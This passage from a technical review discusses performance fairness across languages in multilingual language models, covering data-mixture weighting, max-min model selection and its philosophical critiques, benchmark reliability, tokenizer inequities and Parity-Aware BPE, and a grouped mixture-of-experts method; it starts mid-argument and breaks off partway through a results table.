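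Neither study shows that weights based on data size are good enough. Xin and colleagues searched for the best weights, while Kurin and colleagues did not test languages. The studies also don't cover group DRO, because none of the optimisers they tested minimise the highest risk. They do suggest that, in a fair comparison, a worst-group method should beat fixed weights tuned with equal care.

### Replies to the fixed-weights argument

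Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, show that fixed weights can miss the balanced solutions a developer might want. Suppose, for example, that only three models are achievable for two languages, with risks of (1, 5), (5, 1) and (3.5, 3.5). The third has the lowest maximum risk and is Pareto optimal. But no weighted mean selects it, because its weighted mean is always 3.5, while one of the other two has a weighted mean of 3 or less whatever the weights.

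Hu, Xian and colleagues prove that such gaps are common in simple linear networks that are too small to fit every task. In an experiment on three robot-arm tasks, they tried 100,000 random sets of weights. The resulting models clustered at the edges of the front, doing well on one or two tasks, while MGDA found more balanced ones. The researchers call the findings of Xin and colleagues highly valuable and do not claim to refute them. The proofs cover only networks of two particular sizes in which all tasks share the same input, whereas a multilingual model gets different input in each language.

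They also propose a remedy of picking one of two trained models at random for each input. In the example, choosing between the first two models with equal probability gives an expected risk of 3 on each language, lower than the balanced model's 3.5. But this requires keeping both models, and a developer with both could use the better one for each language.

Choi and colleagues object to keeping the sampling weights fixed throughout training, because a small language may start to overfit long before a large one has finished learning. They therefore train on a high-resource language first, then on a mixture of all the languages. In one experiment, they trained a model on French for 400,000 steps, then on French and Romanian for another 50,000. It did better on Romanian than any model trained with fixed weights, even though it saw less Romanian text, and it did not lose its French completely.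 Training on Romanian alone in the second phase made the model lose much of its ability in French and did not help Romanian as much. The method did not help with French and Chinese, which are both high-resource languages.

The same approach worked at a larger scale. Choi and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English, Hindi, Gujarati, Swahili and Gaelic, with almost 17,000 times as much English data as Gaelic. Training on English first gave the best results in four of the five languages, including the three smallest.

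Raising τ gradually can also help. In *Multi-task Learning for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020), increasing it from 1 to 5 over the first five passes through the data gave better translations than holding it at 5, for both high-resource and low-resource languages.

Foroutan and colleagues found no such benefit in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. They compared training on all languages from the start with three schedules that began with English or a few large languages. Loss on the remaining languages was about the same in all four cases. English improved under some schedules, but those schedules also contained more English. The two results may differ because Choi and colleagues used tiny corpora, which models quickly overfit under fixed sampling, and their schedule is designed to address that problem. These schedules still minimise a weighted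 mean in each phase, so they count against constant weights but only weakly against averaging.

Good weights are also hard to find. Nine training runs cover the options reasonably well for two languages, but a full search for 40 languages, with nine possible values for each free weight, would take about 10³⁷ runs. *AutoScale* (2025) calls finding the best weights with little compute a major open challenge. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025), which revisited the debate on benchmarks outside language, also found that fixed weights can match the optimisers, but that searching for them takes a lot of compute and they are sometimes much less stable.

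### Choosing the mixture with scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts the loss of a larger run. If the formula includes the language mixture, a developer can use it to calculate good sampling rates. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2024) does this for 23 languages in five families. It uses models with 85 million parameters to derive the sampling rates that minimise total loss, and reports that the same rates work well at 1.2 billion. Its law predicts a language's loss from the share of training that goes to the whole language family, so it cannot identify which related languages help.

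ATLAS, the law that Longpre and colleagues fitted to their runs, separates these effects. The predicted loss on a language is

L = E + A / M^α + B / D^β

where M is the number of parameters, D is the effective amount of data, E is the loss that would remain however large both became, and the other symbols are fitted constants. D adds up the language's own tokens, the tokens of up to three partner languages, each multiplied by a transfer weight, and all other tokens multiplied by a common weight.

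Repeated text counts for less. If a language has U unique tokens and training draws d tokens from it, then for d greater than U the law counts only

U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(d/U − 1))) / λ]

The fitted constant λ sets how fast repetition loses its value. With an illustrative λ of 0.5, four passes count as 2.6 passes' worth of new text and ten count as 3.0, which is the limit for any number of passes. Temperature sampling has no such term, so with a high τ, a large part of the budget can go to repeated text from which the model learns almost nothing more.

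On language mixtures left out of the fitting, ATLAS explained 82 percent of the variation in loss, compared with 70 percent for the family-based law. Longpre and colleagues use it mainly to predict losses and do not derive a best mixture. But they calculate that a developer who samples uniformly would need 2.74 times as many training tokens in total and a model 1.4 times as large to cover four times as many languages without raising the loss on any of them. Each language can get by with 32 percent fewer tokens than before because transfer makes up the difference.

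*ShapleyLaw* (2026) fits a law to predict the loss for each language, combines these laws into one prediction, and looks for the data mixture with the lowest predicted loss. A mixture that minimises the mean predicted loss can still leave one language with a much higher loss than the others, but the same per-language predictions could also be used to find the mixture that minimises the highest predicted loss.

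Repetition may also be less harmful in a mixture. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) finds that a scarce source can be repeated far more times without harm when the model also trains on plentiful general data, because the general data limits overfitting. Its scaling law predicts the best share for the scarce source from that source's size and the computing budget. However, the law optimises performance on the scarce source alone, so it does not determine how to divide a budget among many small languages.

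### Mixtures in recent models

Some recent evidence counts against rebalancing. Foroutan and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on English and 25 to 400 other languages, with English always at 40 percent of the tokens. They divided the remaining tokens either in proportion to data size or by temperature sampling with τ = 3.3. With 400 languages, the average English benchmark score was 49.6 percent under proportional sampling and 42.1 percent under τ = 3.3. They attribute the difference partly to transfer from large related languages such as German and French, which get less training at τ = 3.3. The benchmark scores fell much more than one would expect from the English loss, which was almost the same at 2.678 and 2.707.

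As the number of languages rose from 25 to 400, the average loss on groups of non-English languages rose by up to 0.1 under τ = 3.3 but stayed stable under proportional sampling. The researchers recommend cleaning the noisy text in the smallest corpora rather than rebalancing. However, their results for non-English languages are mostly weighted averages over large groups, which can hide gains for the languages that rebalancing is meant to help.

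*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) shows the trade-off in individual languages for Gamayun, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Raising τ from 1.43 to 3.33 increased perplexity on one high-resource language from 7.47 to 8.42 and reduced it on a low-resource language from 3.55 to 3.22. UniMax also worsened performance on the high-resource languages but helped smaller ones somewhat.

Developers of other open models combine several of these methods:

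- *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) repeats under-represented languages up to 2.5 times. Training is uniform across languages for the first 7.5 percent and the last 25 percent, and closer to the natural distribution in between.
- *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) uses a version of UniMax with a cap of six passes. Swedish and Persian get one pass, Estonian about 4.5, and most of the smaller languages reach the cap.
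- *Marco-MoE* (2026) changes the mixture in four stages over 5.1 trillion tokens. It gives medium-resource languages more weight partway through and adds synthetic multilingual text at the end.
- *Apertus* (2025) covers 1,811 languages and reserves about 40 percent of its training text for languages other than English.

These developers set the rates in advance, mostly by data size. Such schedules take little compute and are easy to reproduce, but they do not adjust if a language turns out to be harder than its data size suggests.

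Rebalancing may also matter less than the quality of the text. In *MiniLingua* (2025), a study of a one-billion-parameter model for European languages, raising the share of high-quality data in the last stage of training from 10 to 30 percent cut the validation loss from 2.30 to 2.16. Oversampling low-resource languages in that stage changed the loss by no more than 0.02. That loss combines results across languages, so a gain for a low-resource language could have gone unnoticed.

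## The case for putting the worst-served language first

Rebalancing changes how much each language counts during training, but a developer who has trained several models still has to choose one. *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (Choudhury and Deshpande, 2021) describes a researcher who tests two models in 15 languages. One is better on ten, the other on three, and they tie on two. Researchers in this position usually compare averages, and Choudhury and Deshpande object that these researchers give no formal justification for doing so.

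Proponents of worst-group objectives argue for choosing the model whose lowest per-language score is highest. Developers accept small losses on high-resource languages because multilingual models are meant to help languages with little data. If that is the reason for building such models, it makes little sense to choose between them by a rule that lets gains on the best-served languages offset losses on the worst-served.

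### Five ways to choose

Suppose model X scores 90, 80 and 30 percent on three languages, model Y scores 70, 60 and 40, and model Z scores 40 on all three.

| Principle | Rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | Reject a model if another is at least as good on every language and better on one | Rejects Z, cannot rank X and Y |
| Utilitarian mean | Take the highest mean, weighted or unweighted | X, with an unweighted mean of 66.7 |
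| Equality of accuracy | Take the smallest gap between languages | Z |
| Max-min | Take the highest minimum | Y and Z tie at 40 |
| Lex-min | Take the highest minimum, and break ties by the second-lowest score, then the third-lowest, and so on | Y |

The utilitarian mean is named after the moral theory in which total or average welfare determines how good an outcome is. Choudhury and Deshpande call max-min "Rawlsian" after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) for judging a society's institutions by how the worst-off people fare under them. Maximising the lowest accuracy is the counterpart of minimising the highest risk.

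### The argument for max-min

Choudhury and Deshpande derive max-min from several premises. One is convexity, meaning that any mixture of achievable scores is also achievable. They justify it by imagining a developer who uses model A with probability p and model B otherwise, which gives expected scores of pa + (1 − p)b, where a and b are the two models' lists of scores. Another premise is Pareto efficiency. Together with convexity, it implies that an efficient model maximises some weighted mean of the scores, but it does not determine the weights.

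The "least difference" principle, which they take from Rawls, narrows the choice. Suppose models A and B have the same scores except on languages i and j, where

aᵢ < bᵢ < bⱼ < aⱼ

Language i is behind in both models, but B has the smaller gap. The principle favours B.

The argument also uses two invariance conditions. First, the ranking of models must not depend on which language has which score, so all languages count equally. Second, applying the same increasing function to every score must not change the ranking. The minimum satisfies this second condition, but the mean does not, since a model with a better mean loss can have a worse mean perplexity.

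Hammond and Strasnick each published a theorem in 1976 showing that a choice that meets all these premises must maximise the minimum. Strictly, the premises fit lex-min better than max-min. The least difference principle and lex-min both rank scores of 10, 40 and 50 above 10, 30 and 90, while max-min ranks them equally.

Accepting the least difference principle means accepting the most disputed part of the conclusion, that any gain to the worse-off language can outweigh any loss to the better-off one. The principle requires only that the gap shrink without the two languages changing places, so it favours scores of 11 and 12 over scores of 10 and 90, although one language gains a single point and the other loses 78.

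Weakening the principle so that it applies only when the gain is at least as large as the loss does not avoid this result. The weaker principle still favours 40 and 50 over 10 and 60, which seems reasonable. But an increasing function can turn 10, 40, 50 and 60 into 10, 11, 12 and 90, so the second invariance condition also requires favouring 11 and 12 over 10 and 90. A critic of max-min therefore has to reject that condition too, and hold that the sizes of gains and losses matter as well as their order.

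### Max-min when the weights are unknown

Choudhury and Deshpande also give a utilitarian argument for max-min. A weighted mean needs weights, and the right weights may be unknown or may change after release, as people use the model for different tasks and languages. With wⱼ for the weight on language j, and weights that are never negative and add up to 1, convexity gives

maxₐ min_w (w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ) = min_w maxₐ (w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ)

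On the left, the developer chooses a model before learning the weights, which then turn out as unfavourable as possible. Such weights put everything on the lowest score, so the best choice is the max-min model. On the right, the weights come first and the developer chooses the best model for them. Because the two sides are equal, the max-min model also maximises an ordinary weighted mean for one least favourable set of weights.

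For example, suppose model A scores 90 and 30 on two languages, and model B scores 50 and 70. Using A for a quarter of the inputs and B for the rest gives an expected score of 60 on both languages, the highest minimum that any mixture of the two can reach. The least favourable weights are equal weights, which give A, B and every mixture of them a mean of 60. This mixture scores 60 under any weights, whereas A scores only 30 if all the weight is on the second language.

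This guarantee holds even when one language gets all the weight, a case few developers expect. Choudhury and Deshpande allow for a narrower set of weights based on what the developer knows. For instance, if no language can have more than 1/k of the total weight, the guaranteed score is the mean of the k lowest language scores, and a different model may have the highest guaranteed score.

A developer who doesn't know the weights also doesn't have to prepare for the worst. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists max-min as one of four criteria for decisions without known probabilities. Laplace's principle treats all possibilities as equally likely, which here leads to the equal mean. Savage's minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best alternative is smallest. Hurwicz's criterion combines each option's best and worst outcomes.

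### Low and high costs on the XTREME benchmark

Choudhury and Deshpande apply max-min to published results from *XTREME* (2020), a benchmark of nine tasks in up to 40 languages. *XTREME* took models trained on text in about 100 languages, trained them further on labelled English examples of each task, and tested them in the other languages. XLM-R had the highest average on every task, but MMTE, a model taken from a translation system, had the highest minimum on three: part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on), finding the names of people, places and organisations, and answering questions (TyDi QA).

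| Task | XLM-R average | MMTE average | XLM-R minimum | MMTE minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 72.6 | 72.3 | 15.9 | 43.1 |
| Finding names | 65.4 | 58.3 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| TyDi QA | 65.1 | 58.1 | 31.9 | 49.9 |

On part-of-speech tagging, MMTE's average is 0.3 points lower than XLM-R's, but its lowest score for any language is 27.2 points higher. (A later version of XTREME gives averages of 73.8 for XLM-R and 73.5 for MMTE, the same difference.) The scores for each language, which *FILTER* (2020) reprints, show why. XLM-R is better on 26 of 33 languages, mostly by a few points, but far worse on three: 15.9 against 48.6 in Japanese, 24.6 against 51.9 in Yoruba and 25.7 against 68.1 in Chinese. Japanese and Chinese are high-resource languages.

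Choosing MMTE over XLM-R for finding names lowers the average score by 7.1 points and raises the minimum by only 2.6. Thai has the lowest score in both models, and MMTE's 3.9 out of 100 is little more useful to a Thai speaker than XLM-R's 1.3. XLM-R scores higher on 35 of the 40 languages, by as much as 23 points in Malayalam.

Minimax regret gives a more plausible answer in both cases. On part-of-speech tagging, XLM-R falls as much as 42.4 points short of MMTE, in Chinese, while MMTE falls at most 11.9 points short of XLM-R, in Tagalog. On finding names, the largest shortfall is 11.2 points with XLM-R and 23.0 with MMTE. A developer using minimax regret would therefore choose MMTE for tagging and XLM-R for names. A developer could reach the same choices by comparing averages first and using the minimum only when the averages are close, which Choudhury and Deshpande recommend to researchers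 who prefer the utilitarian mean.

The model with the highest average score across languages often also has the highest minimum score. This is true for seven of the nine tasks in XGLUE, another benchmark that Choudhury and Deshpande examine.

### Harsanyi's objection to absolute priority

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi argues against max-min with the example of a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid local job and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so max-min always selects the New York job, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi calls this highly irrational.

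In a second example, which concerns morality directly, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under Rawls's principle, the second patient gets the drug because they are worse off, although the first would benefit much more. Choosing MMTE for finding names has the same structure, because it puts a small gain in Thai ahead of larger gains in 32 other languages.

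Rawls replied that max-min is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic institutions of a society and not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi answered that scale makes no difference, because a health service also has to decide whether to give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to those who are most hopelessly ill, and its decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. Rawls's reply would not do much to justify using max-min for language models, because choosing a model, even one that affects a great many people, is far from designing a society's institutions.

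A better reply is that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what fairness requires. Both asked what people would choose if they did not know their place in society. Harsanyi assumed an equal chance of being anyone, which leads to average utility, while Rawls ruled out assigning probabilities. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that these assumptions express different moral ideals, so Rawls's choice was not simply an error in decision theory. Examples like the antibiotic still count against max-min, but only as moral judgements, which a defender of Rawls may reject.

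Harsanyi does accept max-min as an approximation in practical work such as designing income taxes, because it requires less detailed comparison of how much different people gain. The same reason can apply to model selection, since a developer may be able to tell which language a model serves worst without knowing what an extra point of accuracy is worth in each language. Max-min can then be a useful guide if scores are comparable across languages. Harsanyi says it works only where it agrees, or nearly agrees, with maximising expected utility. If accuracy stands in for utility, the tagging result meets this condition, but the name-finding result does not.

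### Counting languages or counting speakers

Treating all languages alike gives a language with a million speakers as much weight as one with a billion. Someone who imagined having an equal chance of being any person, as Harsanyi did, would instead weight each language by its number of speakers. A small gain for the million speakers would then not justify a large loss for the billion.

Choudhury and Deshpande find that many criticisms of multilingual models rest on a contrary view, that every language has a right to technology however few people speak it. On this view, weighting languages by number of speakers would reproduce the neglect that multilingual models are supposed to reduce. A developer can reject this view and weight by speakers, but then the derivation of max-min no longer holds, because it requires all languages to count alike.

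Putting the worst-served language first and weighting languages by number of speakers can favour the same model. XLM-R's worst tagging scores include its score for Chinese, which has over a billion speakers, so weighting by speakers would also favour MMTE over XLM-R.

A deeper objection is that only a language's speakers can benefit from a model, not the language itself. Choudhury and Deshpande accept that one could treat a language as a group of users, but say that benchmark accuracy would then be the wrong measure. In some languages, a predictive keyboard may help people far more than a part-of-speech tagger. Choudhury and Deshpande treat languages themselves as the recipients because benchmarks compare models on the same linguistic tasks in every language. This is a practical reason, and it doesn't show that raising the lowest benchmark score helps the people who are worst served.

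The worst-served speakers may not use the worst-served language. Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard (2022), in *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?*, asked 240 people to fill in missing words in English, Spanish, German or French sentences. They grouped the participants by gender and by whether they were native speakers, then measured how often a model's first guess was among each group's answers. XLM-R's average was lowest in Spanish, at 14.2 percent, and highest in German, at 18.2. Yet it scored 13.1 percent for non-native women in German, lower than for any group in Spanish, and its lowest score was 11.4 percent, for non-native men in French.

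A developer could apply max-min to groups of speakers instead of languages. But few benchmarks record who their participants are, and each group's score in this study is based on only about 150 answers. Dividing speakers into smaller groups would make the lowest score depend more on chance.

### Levelling down and zero variance

Levelling down makes some groups worse off and none better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues trace it to measuring fairness only by the gaps between groups, which they call "strict egalitarianism by default". They argue that levelling down needlessly harms people where performance matters, as in medicine, and shows a lack of equal concern for those affected.

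This criticism applies fully to equality of accuracy, which selects model Z in the earlier example. It applies less to max-min, which only lets Z tie with Y, and not at all to lex-min, which never selects a model that is worse than another on some languages and better on none. Choosing MMTE for finding names isn't levelling down in this sense either, because Thai does gain. The problem there is that Thai gains only a little while other languages lose a lot.

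Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum acceptable level of performance for every group. Someone has to decide where to set the minimum, and unlike under max-min, a group that reaches it no longer has priority. Of the four models that Choudhury and Deshpande compare, mBERT and MMTE would meet a minimum of 40 on part-of-speech tagging, and the developer could choose MMTE for its higher average. None of the four would meet a minimum of 10 on finding names, which describes their performance in Thai better than a ranking that puts a model scoring 3.9 first.

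In *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence*, Rust and Søgaard (2023) define linguistic fairness by equality alone, as zero variance in a model's losses across languages. They attribute the idea to Choudhury and Deshpande, but Choudhury and Deshpande describe equal accuracy as a long-term goal and "a constraint and not an objective in itself", and contrast it with max-min.

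A model can have zero variance and still be bad, as with other measures of inequality. Rust and Søgaard themselves point out that random output trivially meets this criterion. In the English part of the fill-in-the-gap study, mT5 performed more equally across groups of speakers than XLM-R, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points against 1.8, but it did worse for every group.

A good model can also have equal losses across languages. Rust and Søgaard show that a model would perform equally well in every language if it represented each sentence and its translations identically. It is therefore reasonable to describe an ideal model as having zero variance in loss across languages, but variance is a poor criterion for choosing between imperfect models.

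### When the lowest score is unreliable

Max-min scores each model only by its worst language, so an error in that language's test can change which model wins. An average over 40 languages is much less sensitive to such an error.

The Thai scores for finding names illustrate the danger. XTREME takes this test from WikiAnn, a dataset that a program labelled from Wikipedia. *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* (2022) objects that such a test can only measure how closely a model reproduces the program's output. In *Developing a Named Entity Recognition Dataset for Tagalog* (2023), researchers relabelled WikiAnn's Tagalog test data by hand and found a large gap between the original labels and their corrections. Both papers give reason to doubt a ranking based on scores of 3.9 and 1.3, although neither checked the Thai labels.

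Without Thai, mBERT has the highest minimum score across languages on this task, at 29.0, narrowly replacing MMTE, at 28.9. XLM-R still has the highest average by a wide margin.

The low Japanese score in part-of-speech tagging is also open to question because XTREME trained the models to tag using only English examples. Dolicki and Spanakis (2021), in *Analysing The Impact Of Linguistic Features On Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained a smaller version of XLM-R on one language at a time. It tagged 98.0 percent of Japanese words correctly after training on Japanese, but only 55.3 percent after training on Chinese, the next-best training language. The score of 15.9 therefore measures how well XLM-R transfers tagging from English to Japanese, which matters less to a developer who has labelled Japanese examples.

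The way a tagger reads the model's output may also contribute. XLM-R splits words into pieces, and many taggers use only the first piece of each word. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021) found in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* that the first piece was just a marker for the start of the word in 92.9 percent of Japanese words, 86.6 percent of Chinese words and 0.8 percent of English words.

Choudhury and Deshpande advise examining languages with unusually high or low scores before applying any rule, and considering how reliable their tests are when deciding whether to include them. This answers the objection only if developers base that decision on evidence about the test, because excluding a language simply for its very low score would remove the cases that max-min is meant to protect. Where a better test exists, using it is preferable to excluding the language. *BHASA* (2023), a set of tests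 for Southeast Asian languages, avoids WikiAnn because of doubts about its quality and uses another dataset for Thai.

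## The case for changing data, tokenizers and architecture instead

Choosing the model with the highest minimum score helps only if at least one candidate is good enough, and for finding names in Thai none was. Training against the worst-served language has a similar limit. It changes how much that language's loss counts, but not the available text, the number of parameters or the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. More weight on a small corpus means more repetition, which helps less each time. Developers choose the tokenizer before training starts, so reweighting cannot change how many tokens it splits a word into. If the model has run out of capacity, extra weight on one language takes capacity from the others. On this view, these limits cause the high loss, and a worst-group objective may keep adding weight to a language whose loss cannot fall much while the other languages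 get worse.

### Difficult languages or poor design

*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, a survey by Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026), concludes that performance gaps rarely come from the languages themselves. It attributes them to interference, to tokenizers and encodings that make some languages' text longer, and to training budgets that count tokens or bytes as if each carried the same amount of meaning. In UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. Some languages may still be harder to model, in which case no remedy would close the gap completely.

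Some of these conclusions have better support from controlled comparisons than others. To study interference, Chang and colleagues trained models with different amounts of text from other languages. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which Rust and colleagues replaced a multilingual tokenizer with monolingual ones. Performance improved on nearly all tasks and languages, and the tokenizer mattered about as much as a language's share of the training data. The evidence on word order is mixed and mostly correlational.

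The evidence on word structure is disputed. Turkish and other agglutinative languages build long words from many parts, each with its own grammatical meaning, while fusional languages such as English pack several meanings into one ending. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) analysed 1,989 monolingual models in 252 languages, trained on matched numbers of tokens, and found that perplexity was higher in agglutinative languages. They found no evidence that the cause was tokenizers splitting words in the wrong places, but some evidence that tokenizer quality mattered.

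The gap shrank most when developers scaled the training data by each language's byte premium, which is the number of bytes the language needs for content that takes one byte in English. Arnett and Bergen analyzed models trained this way, in which a language with a premium of 3 got 30 megabytes of text where English got 10. The difference between the two types of language was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077).

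In *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) object that this comparison relies on perplexities from models with different tokenizers and test texts. They also object to sorting languages into two broad types. English had the second-highest score of 22 languages for splitting words at the right places, and five fusional languages scored above Turkish. They argue that a reliable test would need parallel training and test data in many languages.

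A p-value of 0.077 does not show that the gap has disappeared. The second set of models also had larger vocabularies, so the amount of data was not the only change. The experiment does show that the same number of tokens can carry different amounts of content in different languages, but it does not establish that all languages are equally easy to model.

### The same text in more tokens

In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. The most extreme case for GPT-4's tokenizer was Shan, a language of Myanmar. The tokenizer split one Shan word for "you", which consists of a consonant and three diacritics, into nine tokens, while the English word is a single token.

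Newer tokenizers still have this problem. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, encoded the same news text in 124 languages and varieties and divided each token count by the count for English. The median ratio, or token premium, was between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. Four languages show how much it varies:

| Tokenizer | French | Hindi | Tahitian | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
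| Google Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 1.34 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| OpenAI o200k | 1.36 | 1.61 | 2.08 | 3.24 |
| Alibaba Qwen3 | 1.56 | 4.56 | 2.34 | 6.27 |
| DeepSeek V3/V4 | 1.55 | 2.90 | 2.36 | 6.46 |
| Meta Llama 3 | 1.58 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 8.50 |
| Mistral Tekken | 1.31 | 1.84 | 2.27 | 14.32 |

Khmer needs almost six times as many tokens with Tekken as with Gemma 3, so most of the extra tokens it needs with Tekken compared with English come from the tokenizer's design. With Tekken, a 128,000-token context window holds only as much content in Khmer as about 9,000 tokens hold in English. If training drew equal numbers of tokens from Khmer and English, the model would get about 7 percent as much content in Khmer. A developer could make up for that by sampling Khmer 14 times as often, but this would not lower what Khmer speakers pay per page or let them submit longer documents.

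A language's small share of the tokenizer's training data only partly explains why it needs more tokens. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 monolingual tokenizers for 97 languages. Even with the same amount of data and the same vocabulary size, some languages needed far more tokens than others for the same text. Choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language reduced the differences, and so did allowing tokens to extend across the spaces between words, which most tokenizers forbid. Using bytes as tokens does not remove the differences, because Petrov and colleagues found that Shan takes 3.94 times as many bytes as English for the same text.

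### Parity-Aware BPE

Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the most widely used method for building a tokenizer, starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes. It counts every pair of adjacent tokens in the training text, adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and replaces the pair wherever it occurs. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Each replacement makes the text one token shorter, so merging the most frequent pair shortens the corpus the most. If most of the corpus is in English, most merges will shorten English text.

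Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, change how the algorithm chooses the pair. They use a dev set that contains the same sentences in every language and define the compression rate of language ℓ as

CR(ℓ) = number of sentences / number of tokens needed to encode them

Each merge then takes four steps:

1. Compute CR for every language and find the lowest.
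2. Count adjacent pairs in that language's training text only.
3. Add the most frequent of these pairs to the vocabulary.
4. Replace the pair wherever it occurs, in all languages.

Suppose the same 1,000 sentences take 30,000 tokens in English and 60,000 in Tamil, more than in any other language. In the training text, "t" followed by "h" occurs five million times, and the most frequent Tamil pair occurs 20,000 times. Ordinary BPE merges "t" and "h" because it picks the most frequent pair overall. Parity-Aware BPE merges the Tamil pair instead, and it keeps choosing Tamil pairs until another language needs the most tokens.

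The aim is to make the lowest compression rate as high as possible, which is the max-min rule applied to tokenizers. Parity-Aware BPE is therefore itself a worst-group method, although it does its work before anyone trains the language model. Foroutan and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient of the number of tokens per sentence, which is 0 when all languages need the same number. Each tokenizer here has about 128,000 tokens:

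| Tokenizer training data | Gini, BPE | Gini, Parity-Aware | Tokens per sentence, BPE | Tokens per sentence, Parity-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 languages, FineWeb2 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 36.4 | 36.2 |
| 30 languages, mC4 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 30 languages, mC4, equal documents per language | 0.051 | 0.027 | 37.5 | 38.6 |
| 60 languages, mC4 | 0.144 | 0.083 | 45.0 | 47.2 |

In the first row, inequality falls by 89 percent with almost no change in the average, so the best-compressed languages must need more tokens than before. The second and third rows compare the worst-group rule with rebalancing. Giving ordinary BPE equal numbers of documents per language lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.067 to 0.051, while the worst-group rule lowered it to 0.027 without rebalancing. With 60 languages, the rule was less effective and the average text became about 5 percent longer.

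The method needs little parallel text. With 100 sentences per language instead of 997, the Gini coefficient in the first row rose only from 0.007 to 0.014.

### Equal token counts and model quality

Foroutan and colleagues tested whether fairer tokenizers make better models by training 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and evaluating them on 12 benchmarks in 22 languages. They used a hybrid tokenizer that makes half of its merges by the ordinary BPE rule and half by the parity-aware one. Scores were higher with the hybrid than with ordinary BPE in 14 languages, lower in six and the same in two.

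Most of these differences are within the margin of error. The largest drop, in Persian, was from 42.8 to 39.2 percent, with a standard error of more than 5 points. In Bengali, which had the lowest score, both models did no better than guessing. The results are good evidence against a large loss of quality, but they don't show that the worst-served languages gained. Perplexity gives more support for a gain. With ordinary BPE, perplexity per byte was noticeably higher in a few languages than in the rest. The parity-aware tokenizers removed these outliers while keeping the average about the same.

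Meister, who also worked on Parity-Aware BPE, later obtained a less favourable result when comparing 1.27-billion-parameter models that differed only in their tokenizers. One parity-aware tokenizer had the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.017, but its model's loss per byte was among the highest for BPE tokenizers trained on the same mixture. Across 29 tokenizers, the Gini coefficient had no significant correlation with loss on the languages in the training data.

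Meister offers an explanation but has not tested it. A parity-aware tokenizer gives low-resource languages more of the vocabulary, but if the model's training data is still mostly in other languages, those tokens rarely occur and the model learns little about them. If so, a fairer tokenizer may also need a fairer sampling distribution. Speakers of these languages get lower costs and longer usable context even if accuracy does not improve.

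### Group then Scale

Adding parameters can reduce competition between languages, but training a separate model for each language would give up transfer between them. *Group then Scale* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives each group of similar languages some parameters of its own and shares the rest across all languages. It uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain several alternative sets of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses among them for each token. The model gets larger, but the computation per token stays about the same.

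They first train an existing model for ten steps on each language separately and record how its parameters change. These few steps move the parameters roughly against the language's gradient, so two languages whose changes point in similar directions are unlikely to interfere much. The similarity of two languages x and y is the cosine of the angle between their changes:

sim(x, y) = Δθˣ·Δθʸ / (‖Δθˣ‖ ‖Δθʸ‖)

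A group's score is the similarity of its least similar pair of languages, and the aim is to make the groups' total score as high as possible. Finding the best grouping is too slow, so the program starts with the most similar pair and keeps adding whichever language leaves the group's score highest. When the group is full, it starts another from the remaining languages.

Li and colleagues then convert the 40 percent of layers whose parameters changed most into mixture-of-experts layers. Each layer gets one expert per group, initialised as a copy of the original layer and trained on that group's text. An extra loss term trains the router to identify each token's group, so users do not have to specify the language.

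An experiment on 18 languages separated the effect of grouping from that of added capacity. The researchers further trained the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model. Mean perplexity was 21.6 without experts and 19.5 with six experts. When they assigned languages to the six groups at random, mean perplexity was 20.9, so extra capacity accounts for about a third of the improvement and sensible grouping for the rest.

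The next experiment used 17.7 billion training tokens in 128 languages, divided into 16 groups. Branch-Train-Mix, the strongest competing method, trains a separate model for each group and merges the models into a mixture of experts.

| Mean perplexity in 128 languages | BLOOM, 560 million parameters | BLOOM, 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 154.4 | 71.9 |
| Further training without experts | 20.7 | 14.9 |
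| Branch-Train-Mix | 19.2 | 14.3 |
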